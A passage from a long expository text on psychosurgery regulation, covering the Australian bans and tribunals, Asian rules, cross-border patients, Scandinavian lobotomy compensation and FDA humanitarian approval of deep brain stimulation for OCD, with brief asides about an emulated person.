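The state had not always forbidden psychosurgery. Its *Mental Health Act 1983*, which shares a name with the English Act, covered psychosurgery in a separate division from "prohibited" treatments. The list of prohibited treatments in the 2007 Act is based on one in an Act of 1990, so the ban probably dates from then. The news site Crikey links the state's strict rules to the scandal over deep sleep therapy at Chelmsford Hospital. If that is right, legislators outlawed psychosurgery partly because of the harm a different treatment had done.

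The New South Wales definition of psychosurgery covers lesion operations, as well as electrodes that only stimulate the brain if their main purpose is to influence thoughts, emotions or behaviour. The state's ban therefore includes deep brain stimulation for psychiatric illness. The *Mental Health Regulation 2007* exempted treatment for the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. By the time Chandler and colleagues compared the laws, the exemptions also covered Tourette syndrome, chronic tics, tremor, dystonia and epilepsy, but no psychiatric illness.

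Chandler and colleagues cite two patients whose deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease unexpectedly relieved their long-standing obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In New South Wales, a surgeon could lawfully use DBS to treat Parkinson's, even if it also relieved OCD, but could not use it to treat OCD. Legislators amended the definition of psychosurgery in 2014 but still did not allow DBS for OCD, which disappointed the state's Mental Health Coordinating Council (*Mental Health Amendment (Statutory Review) Bill 2014*, 2014). The ban, in section 83, was still in the Act in March 2024, according to the legal database AustLII (*Mental Health Act 2007*, 2007).

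The Northern Territory's law is just as broad. Under section 58, as published by Northern Territory Legislation, "a person must not perform psychosurgery on another person". The definition includes lesions meant to alter someone's thoughts, emotions or behaviour permanently, and stimulation meant to do so "temporarily", so a surgeon could not defend psychiatric DBS on the grounds that doctors can switch it off.

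Queensland regulates psychosurgery and deep brain stimulation (DBS) separately. Psychosurgery is a criminal offence there (Queensland Law Handbook, 2025), but the offence covers only deliberately damaging or removing brain tissue to treat mental illness. An adult can have DBS with informed consent and a tribunal's approval. *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* (Pugh, Aziz and colleagues, 2019), a paper on English law, recommends a similar separation. Pugh and colleagues think both treatments may be risky enough to need strong safeguards, but they expect the evidence on DBS to improve faster and worry that classing it as psychosurgery would make its rules harder to change. They do not base the separation on DBS being reversible. New South Wales illustrates the problem, because a surgeon there cannot lawfully run a trial of DBS for OCD, however promising the results from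 elsewhere.

The maximum fine in New South Wales is small, at 50 penalty units, or about A$5,500 in 2019. Medicare, Australia's public insurance scheme, lists a fee of A$4,189.60 for implanting electrodes on both sides of the brain. That figure comes from MSAC's *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-refractory obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2023), a report by the committee that advises the government on what to fund. A surgeon would probably worry more about a criminal conviction than the fine, and few hospitals would lend an operating theatre for an illegal procedure.

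### A resolution in Japan and a list in China

Japan's ban is a professional resolution without legal force. The country's psychiatric and neurological society passed this general resolution against psychosurgery in 1975, during a public controversy over the practice. Japanese doctors were enthusiastic about psychosurgery at first but almost completely stopped using it. The resolution was probably not the only cause, since the operations also declined in countries without one. The resolution could still have been effective, because surgeons depend on psychiatrists to refer patients. Its weakness is that psychiatrists have no tribunal to apply to when a patient's case is exceptional.

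China's Ministry of Health issued a notice in 2008 that permits psychosurgery under conditions. According to Chandler and colleagues, only approved hospitals may operate, and only for severe OCD, depression or anxiety that other treatments have failed to relieve. Surgeons may not operate for schizophrenia. A medical ethics committee must approve every case, and provincial health departments must inspect the work and report to the ministry on past operations.

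Limiting surgery to listed diagnoses has an advantage over a general test of benefit, because a surgeon cannot persuade a committee to approve an operation for aggression or addiction if neither is on the list. But the notice's criteria also include signs of brain disease or frequent abnormal brainwaves, which fits poorly with OCD and depression because doctors diagnose both from symptoms. Strictly applied, this criterion could exclude many of the patients the notice is meant to include.

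### Patients whom the law excludes

Many places that permit psychosurgery forbid it for people who are too young, cannot consent or are confined. South Africa's regulations, in acts.co.za's *Mental Health Care Act, 2002* (2002), bar it for anyone who cannot give informed consent. They also require two independent psychiatrists to report whether all earlier treatment has failed. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador excludes patients held in hospital against their will.

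The table compares penalties, using the amounts that Chandler and colleagues give.

| Place | What the law forbids | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | All psychosurgery, including psychiatric DBS | 50 penalty units (about A$5,500 in 2019) |
| Northern Territory | All psychosurgery, including psychiatric DBS | 85 penalty units (about A$13,345 in 2019) |
| Queensland | Lesion operations for mental illness | Two years in prison or 200 penalty units (about A$26,000 in 2019) |
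| Western Australia | Psychosurgery on anyone under 16 | Five years in prison |
| South Australia | Neurosurgery for mental illness on anyone under 16 | Four years in prison or A$50,000 |
| New Zealand | Brain surgery for mental disorder on anyone under 17 | NZ$500, unless the Act specifies another penalty |
| Ontario | Psychosurgery on anyone incapable of consenting | C$25,000 |

The broadest bans carry some of the smallest penalties. A surgeon who gave a competent adult DBS for OCD in Sydney would face a fine, but one who operated on a 15-year-old in Perth could go to prison for five years. The difference makes moral sense, because the adult chose the operation and the child may not have been able to choose. New Zealand is the exception, because its fine is too small to deter anyone. Its parliament replaced the whole Act in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Biggest mental health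 law change in over 30 years* (2026), but the new law does not take effect for two years.

### What European countries do

There is only weak evidence for the common claim that several European countries ban psychosurgery. Pugh and colleagues cite a 2002 European Commission report that listed Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and the UK as the EU members that specifically regulated it. At least three of the five permitted it. England and Wales required certified consent, Ireland required a tribunal's approval, and Portugal's 1998 mental health law required favourable written opinions from two psychiatrists appointed by a national council.

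The evidence for Germany and Denmark is less clear. "Regulating" an operation can include prohibiting it, and Pugh and colleagues also use the word for New South Wales. The Commission's list therefore shows that Germany and Denmark had special rules for psychosurgery, but not that either banned it. The claim of a ban is wrong about Portugal and needs better evidence for the other two.

The review board that Dutch doctors set up for themselves also took Belgian cases, so it applied one standard across a border without a treaty. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, a committee with members from the region's four universities checks whether surgery is appropriate and whether the patient can give informed consent.

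At first the Flemish committee only gave advice. Chandler and colleagues report that the law now appears to require its approval in at least some cases, citing a 2016 ministerial order on what public health insurance pays towards implants. Making payment depend on approval would give the committee power over an expensive treatment such as DBS. The American professional organisations that promised in 1978 to regulate psychosurgery had no such power.

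### Who has crossed a border

The best-documented movement of patients is within Australia. Victoria's Psychosurgery Review Board reported in 2012 that five applications since 2007, about one a year, had concerned patients from other states. China Daily (2011) quotes a surgeon, Professor Bittar, who had seen patients from New South Wales come to Victoria for surgery and wanted the New South Wales ban overturned. These records show that some patients travel, but do not establish that the number is large.

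Bans are also only part of the reason patients travel. One of the applicants in Victoria came from South Australia, which restricts DBS but does not forbid it. In late 2023 MSAC found only three centres in Australia that offered DBS for psychiatric conditions, all in Victoria and Queensland. The Australian Capital Territory allows psychiatric surgery, but nobody there had ever applied for it. Patients in Canberra or Adelaide would have to travel whatever their local law said. But New South Wales, the most populous state, would probably have its own centre if the law allowed one.

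Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee assumed that even if Medicare paid for deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, only five people would have it in the first year and 30 in the sixth. New South Wales has a little under a third of the country's population, so its share in the sixth year would be nine or ten patients.

Patients who travel for surgery also need care after they come home, and the Australian and New Zealand college of psychiatrists (RANZCP) complains that the bans complicate it. Its guidance, *Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) in psychiatric practice* (2022), explains that psychiatric patients often respond only after six to twelve months. During that time doctors keep adjusting the current and patients need a lot of support. Symptoms can return if the battery runs out.

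The New South Wales definition of psychosurgery, in section 83, covers the "use" of electrodes to alter emotions by stimulation, on one or more occasions, and does not mention implanting them. Read literally, it would make a Sydney psychiatrist guilty of performing psychosurgery for adjusting a returning patient's stimulator. A court might well reject that reading, but a cautious doctor might not want to test it.

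Movement between countries is much harder to document. Chandler and colleagues found medical tourism advertisements offering lesion surgery and DBS for psychiatric disorders, and they cite an example from Mexico, which has no law specific to psychosurgery. These advertisements don't show that foreigners are having the operations, and Chandler and colleagues think widespread migration is unlikely for now because the treatments are expensive and mostly experimental. Foreign patients may have gone to China before the 2008 notice, but the researchers, who include a neurosurgeon working in China, report no cases.

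Around 2000, surgeons in Russia and China also destroyed brain tissue in people addicted to heroin. Those operations show what surgeons may attempt when rules are loose. They are not evidence that patients or surgeons moved between countries, because Russian and Chinese surgeons could find such patients at home.

Cost and distance probably keep many patients from travelling, but they would not protect an emulated person. An operator could copy Ana's program to a computer in a country with no rules on editing, without asking her and perhaps within minutes.

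There is even less evidence that surgeons relocate. Chandler and colleagues warn that research prohibited in one country may go ahead in another, but they do not name a surgeon or project that moved. Their main concern is operations for aggression in people with intellectual disabilities, many of whom cannot consent. Researchers cannot study this group in a country that limits surgery to competent patients, so they have an incentive to work elsewhere. But a study in a poorer country with few rules does not prove that anyone was avoiding the law, because lesion operations remain more common where patients cannot afford DBS, and surgeons study the operations they perform.

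### Whether bans protect people

Critics of the Australian bans argue that they deny patients a treatment available across the state border. *Mental health legislation and psychiatric treatments in NSW* (Loo, Trollor and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the ban did not fit the clinical evidence and discriminated against psychiatric patients who might benefit from DBS. The RANZCP sees "no scientific or legal rationale" for banning DBS in psychiatry while leaving its use in neurology unrestricted.

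That is too strong. The college's own guidance calls DBS an established treatment for Parkinson's disease but finds too little evidence to support its general use in psychiatry outside clinical trials. It also cites a meta-analysis in which a third of OCD patients had significant adverse effects. These are scientific reasons to treat the two uses differently, but they support limiting psychiatric DBS to careful trials, with a possible exception for the most severe OCD, whereas New South Wales forbids the trials as well.

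The best defence of a ban is that most people do not travel. A ban in one state almost completely protects confined patients, who cannot leave and whose consent is hardest to trust, even if wealthier patients can avoid it. If only one patient a year crosses into Victoria, the ban has probably prevented more operations than it has moved there.

But preventing an operation does not always protect the patient. Some of those who stayed at home may have been competent adults with severe OCD who wanted surgery and would have improved. They may have lacked money or a relative to go with them, or been too ill to make repeated journeys. MSAC noted that cost was already a significant barrier to private treatment. A ban that people can avoid by travelling therefore selects patients by their ability to pay and travel, whereas a tribunal at least tries to select them by need and capacity.

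A patient who goes from Sydney to Melbourne gives up the protection of a ban but gains a tribunal hearing and compulsory follow-up reports. A patient who answers an advertisement abroad may get neither of these safeguards. The export argument is therefore stronger for overseas clinics than within Australia, although there is little evidence of movement to those clinics, while movement within Australia is documented.

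For competent adults who want DBS, Victoria's system seems better than its neighbour's ban. It can refuse bad cases individually, and the results go to an official who can learn from them. A ban is easier to defend for confined people, especially where no independent body can check their consent.

### Common rules and shared records

RANZCP wants every Australian state and territory, and New Zealand, to change their laws so that carefully selected patients have the same access to DBS wherever they live. Chandler and colleagues more broadly ask governments and professional associations to bring their standards closer together and enforce them. They would also steer research on vulnerable patients towards countries that can supervise it and make sure researchers publish the results.

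Uniform rules would remove a reason to travel, but they would not necessarily be good rules. A uniform national ban, for example, would end the journeys to Victoria and leave overseas clinics as the only option. Countries also disagree about whether a relative or a court may ever consent for a patient. They could more easily agree on what doctors must record.

Chandler and colleagues want doctors to collect and share detailed data on every case, while protecting patients' privacy, because the operations are so rare. Existing reports often fall short of this. Texas, for example, requires quarterly figures on patients' age, sex and race, how many were involuntary, and who paid, as well as autopsy findings for anyone who dies within 14 days of treatment. These figures could show whether hospitals were singling out a minority, but not whether patients got better.

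A proposed Australian registry would fill that gap for one treatment, DBS for OCD. The psychiatrist Philip Mosley, who asked for Medicare to cover the treatment, planned to register all past and future Australian cases, with electrode positions, psychiatric outcomes and adverse events. MSAC supported public funding but doubted that Medicare was the right way to pay. It also wanted the registry set up first, with quality-of-life measures added. RANZCP's *Information on Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) funding models* (2024) reports that the Medicare application failed in February 2024 and that the college was looking for other ways to fund the treatment. If the registry also recorded where each patient lived, it would show how many people leave New South Wales for treatment.

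## Inquiries into lobotomy and compensation in Scandinavia since the 1990s

Bans and tribunals came too late for people who had already had a lobotomy. In 1996 Norway's parliament voted to compensate every surviving patient in the country, whether or not a doctor had done anything wrong. A year later, Sweden's parliament refused to do the same. Denmark apologised in 2023 to people who had lived in its institutions for the disabled, a group that must include some lobotomy patients.

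### Operations and deaths

Tranøy (1996), in *Lobotomy in Scandinavian Psychiatry*, found that Scandinavian hospitals lobotomized 2.5 times as many people per head as American ones. The rate varied widely between Scandinavian countries. H-Madness' *Book announcement history of Danish lobotomy* (2010) gives the historian Jesper Vaczy Kragh's count of more than 4,000 Danish operations between 1939 and 1956, or about one for every thousand people in a population of about four million. Even if American surgeons performed the 40,000 operations that the National Commission cited, the Danish rate was nearly four times theirs.

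Norway was close behind. Torkildsen's *Lessons to be learnt from the history of lobotomy* puts the Norwegian total at about 3,000 between 1940 and 1960, when the country had a little over three million people. Norwegian investigators estimated about 1,500 operations for Sweden, which had roughly seven million people. That estimate would put the Swedish rate slightly below the American one, but nobody had counted the Swedish operations properly.

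Gaustad, a mental hospital in Oslo, Norway, began lobotomies in the 1940s. Of the first 35 women operated on, 18 (51%) died straight after the operation, compared with 6% of patients in the large British review. Ersland, Kringlen and colleagues (1993), in *Lobotomy at the Gaustad hospital*, studied the records of 300 patients who had lobotomies there and 19 who had stereotactic surgery, all between 1941 and 1972. They traced the many early deaths to one surgeon.

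### A student's count

In 1988 a former patient named Mads Berge publicly asked the Norwegian state for compensation. The health directorate advised parliament's justice committee to refuse, because doctors in Norway and abroad had accepted lobotomy as defensible at the time. An official there thought it pointless to count the people who had undergone the operation, and compared it to looking for a needle in a haystack.

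That remark comes from Joar Tranøy's *Sprengningen av de lukkede rom*, an openly partisan memoir of the affair. In 1989 Tranøy was a psychology student on a placement at Gaustad. He had befriended Arnold Juklerød, a patient the hospital ordered students to avoid, and Juklerød passed on old nurses' stories of many patients dying in surgery. That autumn Tranøy went to the national statistics office and read the annual reports mental hospitals had filed between 1941 and 1959.

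Tranøy's totals were far higher than the psychiatrists' figures, and he did not need access to any patient's file to compile them. Gaustad had admitted to 227 lobotomies, but he found at least 426. A former senior doctor at Lier, another hospital, remembered eight or ten, but the reports showed 373. Board members of the Norwegian Psychiatric Association had put the national total at 800, while Tranøy counted nearly 2,500.

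In 1990 he published a pamphlet that accused Gaustad of falsifying its history and named the doctors responsible. The newspaper Dagbladet ran a large story on the deaths. The university opened an investigation into the pamphlet, and he lost his permission to read patients' records for his doctorate. *Wir meinen es doch gut* (Wittich, 1998) describes how survivors formed a group called Lobos to demand compensation. They got a state inquiry in January 1991, with support from the politician Erling Folkvord and continued press coverage.

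People were still arguing about the hospital's conduct fifteen years later. In *Arroganse*, Hegelstad and Isdahl (2005) replied to Thorvald Steen, who had told an interviewer that Gaustad's managers arrogantly dismissed Tranøy's analysis. Whether or not they were arrogant, the figures the psychiatrists gave the public were badly wrong, and that error probably helped the survivors' cause more than the pamphlet's strong language did.

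### Judging doctors by the standards of their time

Norway's government asked a committee to establish the facts about lobotomy in the country from 1941 to 1990. The committee's report was published in 1992 as NOU 1992: 25, in the state's series of official inquiries. According to the government's 2004 white paper *Erstatningsordning for krigsbarn og erstatningsordninger for romanifolk/tatere*, the committee found no grounds for compensation, because professionals had considered lobotomy defensible at the time of the operations.

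The investigators used a sample of 319 patient records, evidently the same ones that Ersland and colleagues studied. They judged that about half of the patients had not changed, 35% had improved and 5% had become worse. Another 10% had died. The investigators also judged the ethics of the operations by what psychiatrists at the time could have known from the literature. They considered 64% defensible and 28% doubtful, and found clear ethical failings in 9%, such as a weak medical reason for operating, pressure to consent, false information about the effects, or force.

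What a conscientious doctor would have thought in 1950 is hard to reconstruct, and the records contain only what doctors chose to write down. Few would have noted that they had misled a family, so 9% is probably too low. Even if the grades were right, more than a third of the operations were doubtful or worse. The committee's conclusion about compensation concerned lobotomy as a method, but each survivor had undergone a particular operation, sometimes performed for a poor reason and by a dangerous surgeon.

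Doctors at the time also disagreed about the method. Wittich reports that the head of neurosurgery at Ullevål, another Oslo hospital, firmly rejected lobotomy. Two Swedish researchers, Gösta Rylander and Torsten Bingley, had warned about its risks by 1947. In September 1950 a senior Norwegian health official asked the magazine Aktuell to drop a planned feature on lobotomy. He feared that pictures of doctors pushing sharp instruments through patients' eye sockets would make it harder to get relatives to support the operation, which implies that he did not think they already understood what they were agreeing to.

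The committee criticised surgeons for continuing to perform lobotomies, and performing them more often, without enough regard for the deaths. It also criticised hospital directors and the health authorities for not stepping in. Steen called the committee's assessment of lobotomy merciless. But the committee did not want to fault the doctors' ethical awareness, because they had very few effective treatments to offer.

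Torkildsen, a neurologist, also warns against easy blame. He points out that the promoters of lobotomy were idealists who believed they were relieving suffering, and that later generations may condemn treatments doctors now trust. He is probably right about their motives, but good motives do not explain why nobody stopped a surgeon after more than half of the first 35 women had died, when it was possible even then to see that something was wrong.

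### A payment to every survivor

Norway already had a general scheme for ex gratia payments, which a state makes because it thinks them fair, without accepting that it owes them. So many lobotomy patients applied in the early 1990s that the social affairs ministry had guidelines drawn up in September 1993. Under these guidelines, having had a lobotomy was not enough to qualify for payment. Applicants had a stronger case if their diagnosis was unusual for the operation, if doctors had observed them only briefly and hardly tried other treatment, or if they were young when they had the operation. The board that decided the cases also considered how the operation had affected each person.

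Parliament's justice committee wanted support for everyone and twice asked the government to look into it. In June 1996 parliament voted to pay 100,000 kroner, then about 25,000 German marks, to every living person who had had a lobotomy. The government still maintained that doctors had not been negligent and that the state was not legally liable. It justified the payment on the grounds that lobotomy was irreversible, changed people's personalities, carried a high risk of injuries such as epilepsy, and had killed many patients.

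The table compares the new payment with the alternatives, using the white paper by Regjeringen.

| | Damages in court | Ordinary ex gratia payment | 1996 lobotomy payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The state must be legally responsible, usually through negligence | Not required, though the 1993 guidelines favoured people whose operation was questionable | Not required |
| Harm | The claimant must show an injury or loss and its cause | Suffering or loss must be probable | The operation itself is enough |
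| Time limit | Old claims expire | None | Expiry of old claims did not matter |
| Amount | Meant to cover the whole financial loss | Set case by case, normally up to 200,000 kroner by 2004 | 100,000 kroner for everyone |

The scheme's main advantage for survivors was that they did not have to prove what a doctor had done wrong in 1948. By the end of 1997, the health authority that ran the scheme had paid 447 people a total of 44.7 million kroner. They were about 15% of everyone who had undergone the operation if the national total was 3,000, or about 18% if it was 2,500.

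The drawback of this simplicity was that nobody received an official finding that they had been wronged, and Parliament could set whatever sum it liked. The government called 100,000 kroner a very good offer, since it owed nothing and most ex gratia payments were about that size. But Norway had offered up to 500,000 kroner each to haemophiliacs infected with HIV through blood transfusions. The difference is hard to justify, since many of the haemophiliacs caught the virus before anyone could have screened for it.

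The Norwegian government paid nothing to the families of patients who had died. It reasoned that a change of personality had burdened relatives less than patients, and that the money was for the operation, not for financial loss. This is a fair reason not to pay the children of someone who lived for decades after surgery, but a poor one when the patient died on the operating table, since the government had cited the deaths to justify paying compensation at all. Other Norwegian settlements, including those for Jewish property seized during the war and for prisoners of the Japanese, did pay the next of kin.

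Some survivors also felt, even after receiving the flat sum, that the state had not heard their complaint. Justis- og politidepartementet's *Billighetserstatninger av statskassen* (2000), a justice ministry submission to parliament, describes a man born in 1950 whose doctors had lobotomized him to try to stop involuntary jerks in his arms and legs. He received the 100,000 kroner and applied for more under the ordinary scheme. The health authority advised against paying him more because his doctors had first tried many other treatments, and the board refused his application. He appealed to parliament, arguing that the operation had degraded him and that he had experienced his months on a special ward as one continuous experiment.

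His jerks were a movement problem, so a definition of psychosurgery based on the surgeon's purpose might not cover his operation. Norway compensated him anyway, because eligibility depended on which operation a person had undergone.

### Sweden's refusal

In 1997 Sweden debated whether to follow Norway's example and compensate lobotomy patients, while the country was also arguing about its past policy of sterilizing people it considered unfit. Supporters in parliament argued that lobotomy was comparable to forced sterilization because critics had called it an abuse from the beginning. The majority replied that doctors had followed the science and accepted practice of a time before antipsychotic drugs. In October parliament rejected compensation by 276 votes to 30.

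The psychiatrist Per Mindus, who had worked in Norway during its controversy, thought the comparison with sterilization overlooked the purpose of the two procedures. In his reading of the literature, doctors deciding on a lobotomy had cared mainly about the patient's illness and ability to function, and very little about heredity, hospital budgets or the good of society. He found it harder to see what a sterilized person had gained. He accepted that lobotomy patients had a strong claim where doctors had obtained consent improperly. He also accepted that both lobotomized and sterilized people resembled other patients harmed by since-abandoned treatments, such as certain operations for stomach ulcers.

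The difference in purpose matters when deciding how much to blame a doctor or a government, but it matters less to someone who has permanently lost her initiative. Purposes were also more mixed than Mindus acknowledged, since the Norwegian investigators listed the shortage of hospital beds among the reasons lobotomy spread.

Niels Lynöe, another participant in the debate, proposed a kind of insurance for people injured by treatments that were standard in their day. It would pay if doctors had operated for too wide a range of conditions, if the surgical technique was poor, or if the patient's quality of life had fallen out of proportion to any benefit. Patients whose lives a lobotomy had saved or improved would get nothing. Mindus liked the idea but dreaded sorting patients into these groups, and wondered whether Norway's ex gratia payment was better.

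One of Lynöe's examples shows how difficult it would be to sort the cases. A Swedish woman with severe anxiety, suicidal impulses and a barbiturate addiction had a lobotomy in 1966. Afterwards she was almost free of anxiety without drugs, and said she was satisfied in every respect. She had also become sluggish, gained 13 kilograms, lost all sexual desire and stopped caring what others thought of her. Two professors considered these changes acceptable given the benefits. Lynöe's insurance would probably have refused her because she was better by her own account, while Norway would have paid her without assessing whether the professors were right.

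Sweden did compensate people it had sterilized, under a 1999 law. The state had sterilized them as a matter of policy, whereas doctors, patients and families had decided on lobotomies. This distinction is coherent, but Sweden drew it while knowing little about its own lobotomies. When researchers at Umeå University began the first broad study of the subject, they noted that very little was known even about how widely surgeons had used the operation.

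### Denmark's apology

Kragh's thesis analysed 50 years of patient records from one of Denmark's national psychiatric hospitals, according to Medical Museion's *Ph.D. defence*. He also found that surgeons had lobotomized at least 300 mentally handicapped people between 1947 and 1983, some of them children. About 7.6% of these patients died. Medical Xpress' *Mentally handicapped Danes lobotomised until 1983* (2010) quotes him as saying that doctors did not expect to cure them completely and "wanted to pacify them". Mindus's defence of the doctors' intentions is weakest for these patients, because calming them mainly benefited the institution.

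More than a decade later, the state began to examine how it had treated disabled people in its care. DKNyt's *Socialminister forventer undskyldning til handicappede* mentions the lobotomies and reports that the social affairs minister, Astrid Krag, expected an apology to follow the inquiry. The historians' report, *Historisk udredning vedrørende børn, unge og voksne anbragt i særforsorgens institutioner 1933-1980* (Petersen, Seidelin and colleagues, 2022), covered institutions for people with disabilities. DKNyt's *Undskyldning er på vej til tidligere anbragte i særforsorgen* reports that about 27,500 people had lived in them and that nobody knew how many were still alive.

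Krag's successor, Pernille Rosenkrantz-Theil, delivered the apology in Horsens on 11 September 2023. DW's *Denmark apologizes for abuse of people with disabilities* (2023) reports that she apologised on behalf of the state for decades of abuse. In her speech, *Pernille Rosenkrantz-Theils undskyldningstale til tidligere anbragte i sær- og åndssvageforsorgen*, she acknowledged that some listeners had doubted they would ever hear the apology.

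She had earlier stressed that much of the abuse, which included violence, neglect and sexual assault, was illegal when it happened. Denmark therefore avoided the Norwegian argument about the standards of the time. For the same reason, the apology fits lobotomy poorly, because lobotomy was a legal treatment that respected doctors recommended. The apology also covered only the disability institutions up to 1980, so it excluded most of the 4,000 psychiatric patients and anyone operated on in the last three years Kragh documented.

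An apology also costs less than a settlement. *State will say sorry for violence, sexual abuse and forced castration* (Haw, 2023) reported that legal battles over compensation were still going on when the Danish government announced its apology. Denmark seems never to have created a payment for lobotomy patients, although a bill published in Folketingstidende, the parliamentary gazette, provides compensation for people given contraception without their consent in Greenland or Denmark between 1960 and 1991.

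### What could still be proved

By the 1990s it was often impossible to establish whether a patient had agreed to a lobotomy. Ersland and colleagues found that Gaustad had usually asked relatives for consent but had often given them questionable information. A signature in a file cannot show what the doctor said beforehand, and most of the people who could have testified about it were dead. Wittich reports that a single senior doctor could decide on a lobotomy informally, without a second opinion, so there was often no other doctor's view to consult.

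Norway's ordinary ex gratia scheme made some allowance for missing records. Government departments had to investigate incomplete applications themselves, and the board could relax its demand for documents if a public body had destroyed them. This was fair, because otherwise a hospital could defeat a claim by destroying its records. A compulsory register of operations, like the one the National Commission had wanted, would have greatly reduced the problem.

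The Norwegian health authority used advertisements and circulars to find survivors, but lobotomy often left people apathetic and without initiative, which made them less likely to respond or fill in a form. Some of those entitled to the money may therefore have missed it because the operation had harmed them so badly. An official who holds the patient records could write to each survivor or have someone apply on their behalf, and Ana would need the same help.

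Personality change was the hardest harm to prove. A patient's passivity in 1996 might have come from the surgery, schizophrenia, forty years in hospital, old age or several of these together. Few doctors had recorded what their patients cared about before surgery, and a sister who remembered might be eighty by then. If Norway had demanded proof of harm, it would probably have paid for epilepsy and paralysis, which a doctor can examine, and rejected claims for lost warmth or drive. It avoided this by treating the operation as the injury, which meant that patients who had recovered well received the same payment as those who had lost nearly everything.

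## Deep brain stimulation as a regulated device

Soon after the Norwegian and Swedish parliaments debated paying lobotomy survivors, surgeons began to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) with deep brain stimulation (DBS). They aimed the current at the fibres that a capsulotomy destroys, hoping for the same relief. But DBS depends on a manufactured implant, so in the United States it came under medical device law.

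Regulating deep brain stimulation as a device gave federal officials a power that Califano's Department had lacked over psychosurgery in the 1970s. A surgeon still needed no federal approval to burn part of the internal capsule, but a company needed it to sell a stimulator for the same purpose.

### Full approval and the humanitarian exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally gives a high-risk device full approval only if the maker provides reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for a stated use. Trials that could show this are hard to run and finance for rare conditions, because there are few patients to enroll and few buyers for the device. Congress therefore created the humanitarian device exemption in 1990. Under the FDA's (1996) rules, the condition had to affect fewer than 4,000 Americans a year. Congress later raised the limit to 8,000.

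According to FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE) Program* (2019), the maker has to show three things:

- The device poses no unreasonable or significant risk, and its probable benefit outweighs its risks.
- No comparable device with ordinary approval is available.
- The condition affects no more than 8,000 people in the United States each year.

FDA considers a benefit "probable" if it can reasonably conclude from the evidence that patients are likely to benefit. That evidence can include animal studies, engineering tests or computer models, and FDA accepts more uncertainty when the condition is rarer. In return, the maker usually may not sell the device at a profit and must state on the label that the device's effectiveness for this use "has not been demonstrated".

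A hospital's institutional review board, or another suitable local committee, must approve the device before doctors there use it. Under the exemption, the committee can approve it once for the whole hospital, whereas the National Commission had wanted the same kind of board to approve every psychosurgery patient and check each patient's consent. The committee may set conditions, such as proof that other treatments have failed, or insist on a consent form, but FDA leaves both to its discretion. Ordinary medical law still requires the patient's consent, though nobody outside the treating team has to confirm it.

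### The evidence from 26 patients

FDA designated DBS a humanitarian device for OCD in 2005. FDAnews' *Medtronic's Activa DBS Receives HUD Designation for OCD* (2005) described DBS as an alternative to capsulotomy, a form of "destructive, irreversible neurosurgery". FDA followed with a humanitarian exemption in February 2009, limited to adults with chronic, severe OCD who had not improved on at least three SSRIs, the antidepressants doctors usually prescribe for the disorder. An FDA record (2014) still classed the product as an implanted brain stimulator "for behavior modification", so officials plainly knew that it served the same purpose as psychosurgery.

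Medtronic's *Reclaim DBS Therapy for OCD* (2011), the maker's clinical summary, covers 26 patients at three American centres and one in Europe. The patients had been ill for an average of 22 years, and all scored at least 30 on the standard OCD scale, which counts as severe. At the last follow-up, scores had fallen by at least 35% in 16 patients (62%) and by at least 25% in three more.

Two centres also ran a blinded comparison, with the current on for some patients and off for others. The National Commission's studies had no comparison like this. In the first period, the average score fell from 34.3 to 13.1 in the nine patients with the current on, and from 32.7 to 30.1 in the seven with it off. All 16 had undergone the surgery, so the operation and the surgeon's attention cannot easily explain the difference. But the sample was small, and some patients may have guessed that the current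 was on, since stimulation caused tingling in six of the 26 patients and odd tastes or smells in five.

Eleven patients had serious adverse events. Five of them became suicidal or more depressed, and two bled inside the skull. Stimulation also made nine patients hypomanic, meaning unusually elated or overactive. Four patients gave up on DBS, and two of them had their implants removed and had a capsulotomy instead.

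### Proper trials or early access

In February 2011 the medical ethicist Joseph Fins and his colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* that the FDA had misused the exemption. Their central figure, given in Tate's *If the FDA is wrong, what is the IRB supposed to do?*, was that about half a million Americans had this form of OCD, far more than the law allowed for an exemption and enough for proper clinical trials. FDAnews' *Study Questions Exemption for DBS, FDA Protests* (2011) reports that Fins also complained that the exemption left it unclear whether DBS was research or therapy. According to Psychiatric Times' *Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery for OCD*, the critics wanted the exemption rescinded and the law revisited. The FDA rejected their study as biased and full of omissions.

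The two sides were counting different people. HCPLive's *FDA Approves First DBS Device for OCD* reports that Medtronic expected DBS to suit fewer than 4,000 patients a year. FDA applies its limit to new cases each year, whereas half a million is the number of people ill at one time. But even if those half a million people each stayed ill for 40 years, there would be about 12,500 new cases a year (500,000 ÷ 40), still too many for the exemption. The exemption therefore depends on defining the condition as OCD so severe and resistant to treatment that brain surgery is reasonable. This is defensible for OCD, but a company could make almost any common illness qualify as rare by counting only its worst cases.

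A condition can also be rare enough to qualify for the exemption and still common enough for a better trial than the one Medtronic had. Medtronic's press release on the OCD exemption also announced the first enrolment in a randomised trial of DBS for depression. That trial could recruit more easily because depression is far more common, but it shows that the company could organise a randomised trial. Researchers without company backing had a harder time. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes the federal permission they need for a device trial as often arduous, slow and expensive.

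Supporters of the exemption replied that desperately ill people should not have to wait. Pinckard-Dover, Ward and Foote (2021), of the University of Florida, one of the early trial centres, make this case in *The Decline of Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*. They think well under 8,000 patients a year are suitable, and describe dramatic improvements in most of their own patients. They add that the paperwork steers patients towards large, experienced hospitals.

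Figures from Pinckard-Dover and colleagues show how little access the exemption provided. Before 2009, six of seven suitable patients at their hospital had the surgery, and a federal research grant paid for it. Afterwards, only nine of 18 did. Seven of the patients who missed out had private insurers that refused to pay, and one patient paid $104,000 for the surgery. The hospital performed about 0.8 operations a year both before and after the exemption, although Pinckard-Dover and colleagues call this a decline in treatment. The number of suitable patients who went without surgery grew. A larger trial also collapsed because it relied on insurers to pay for the operations.

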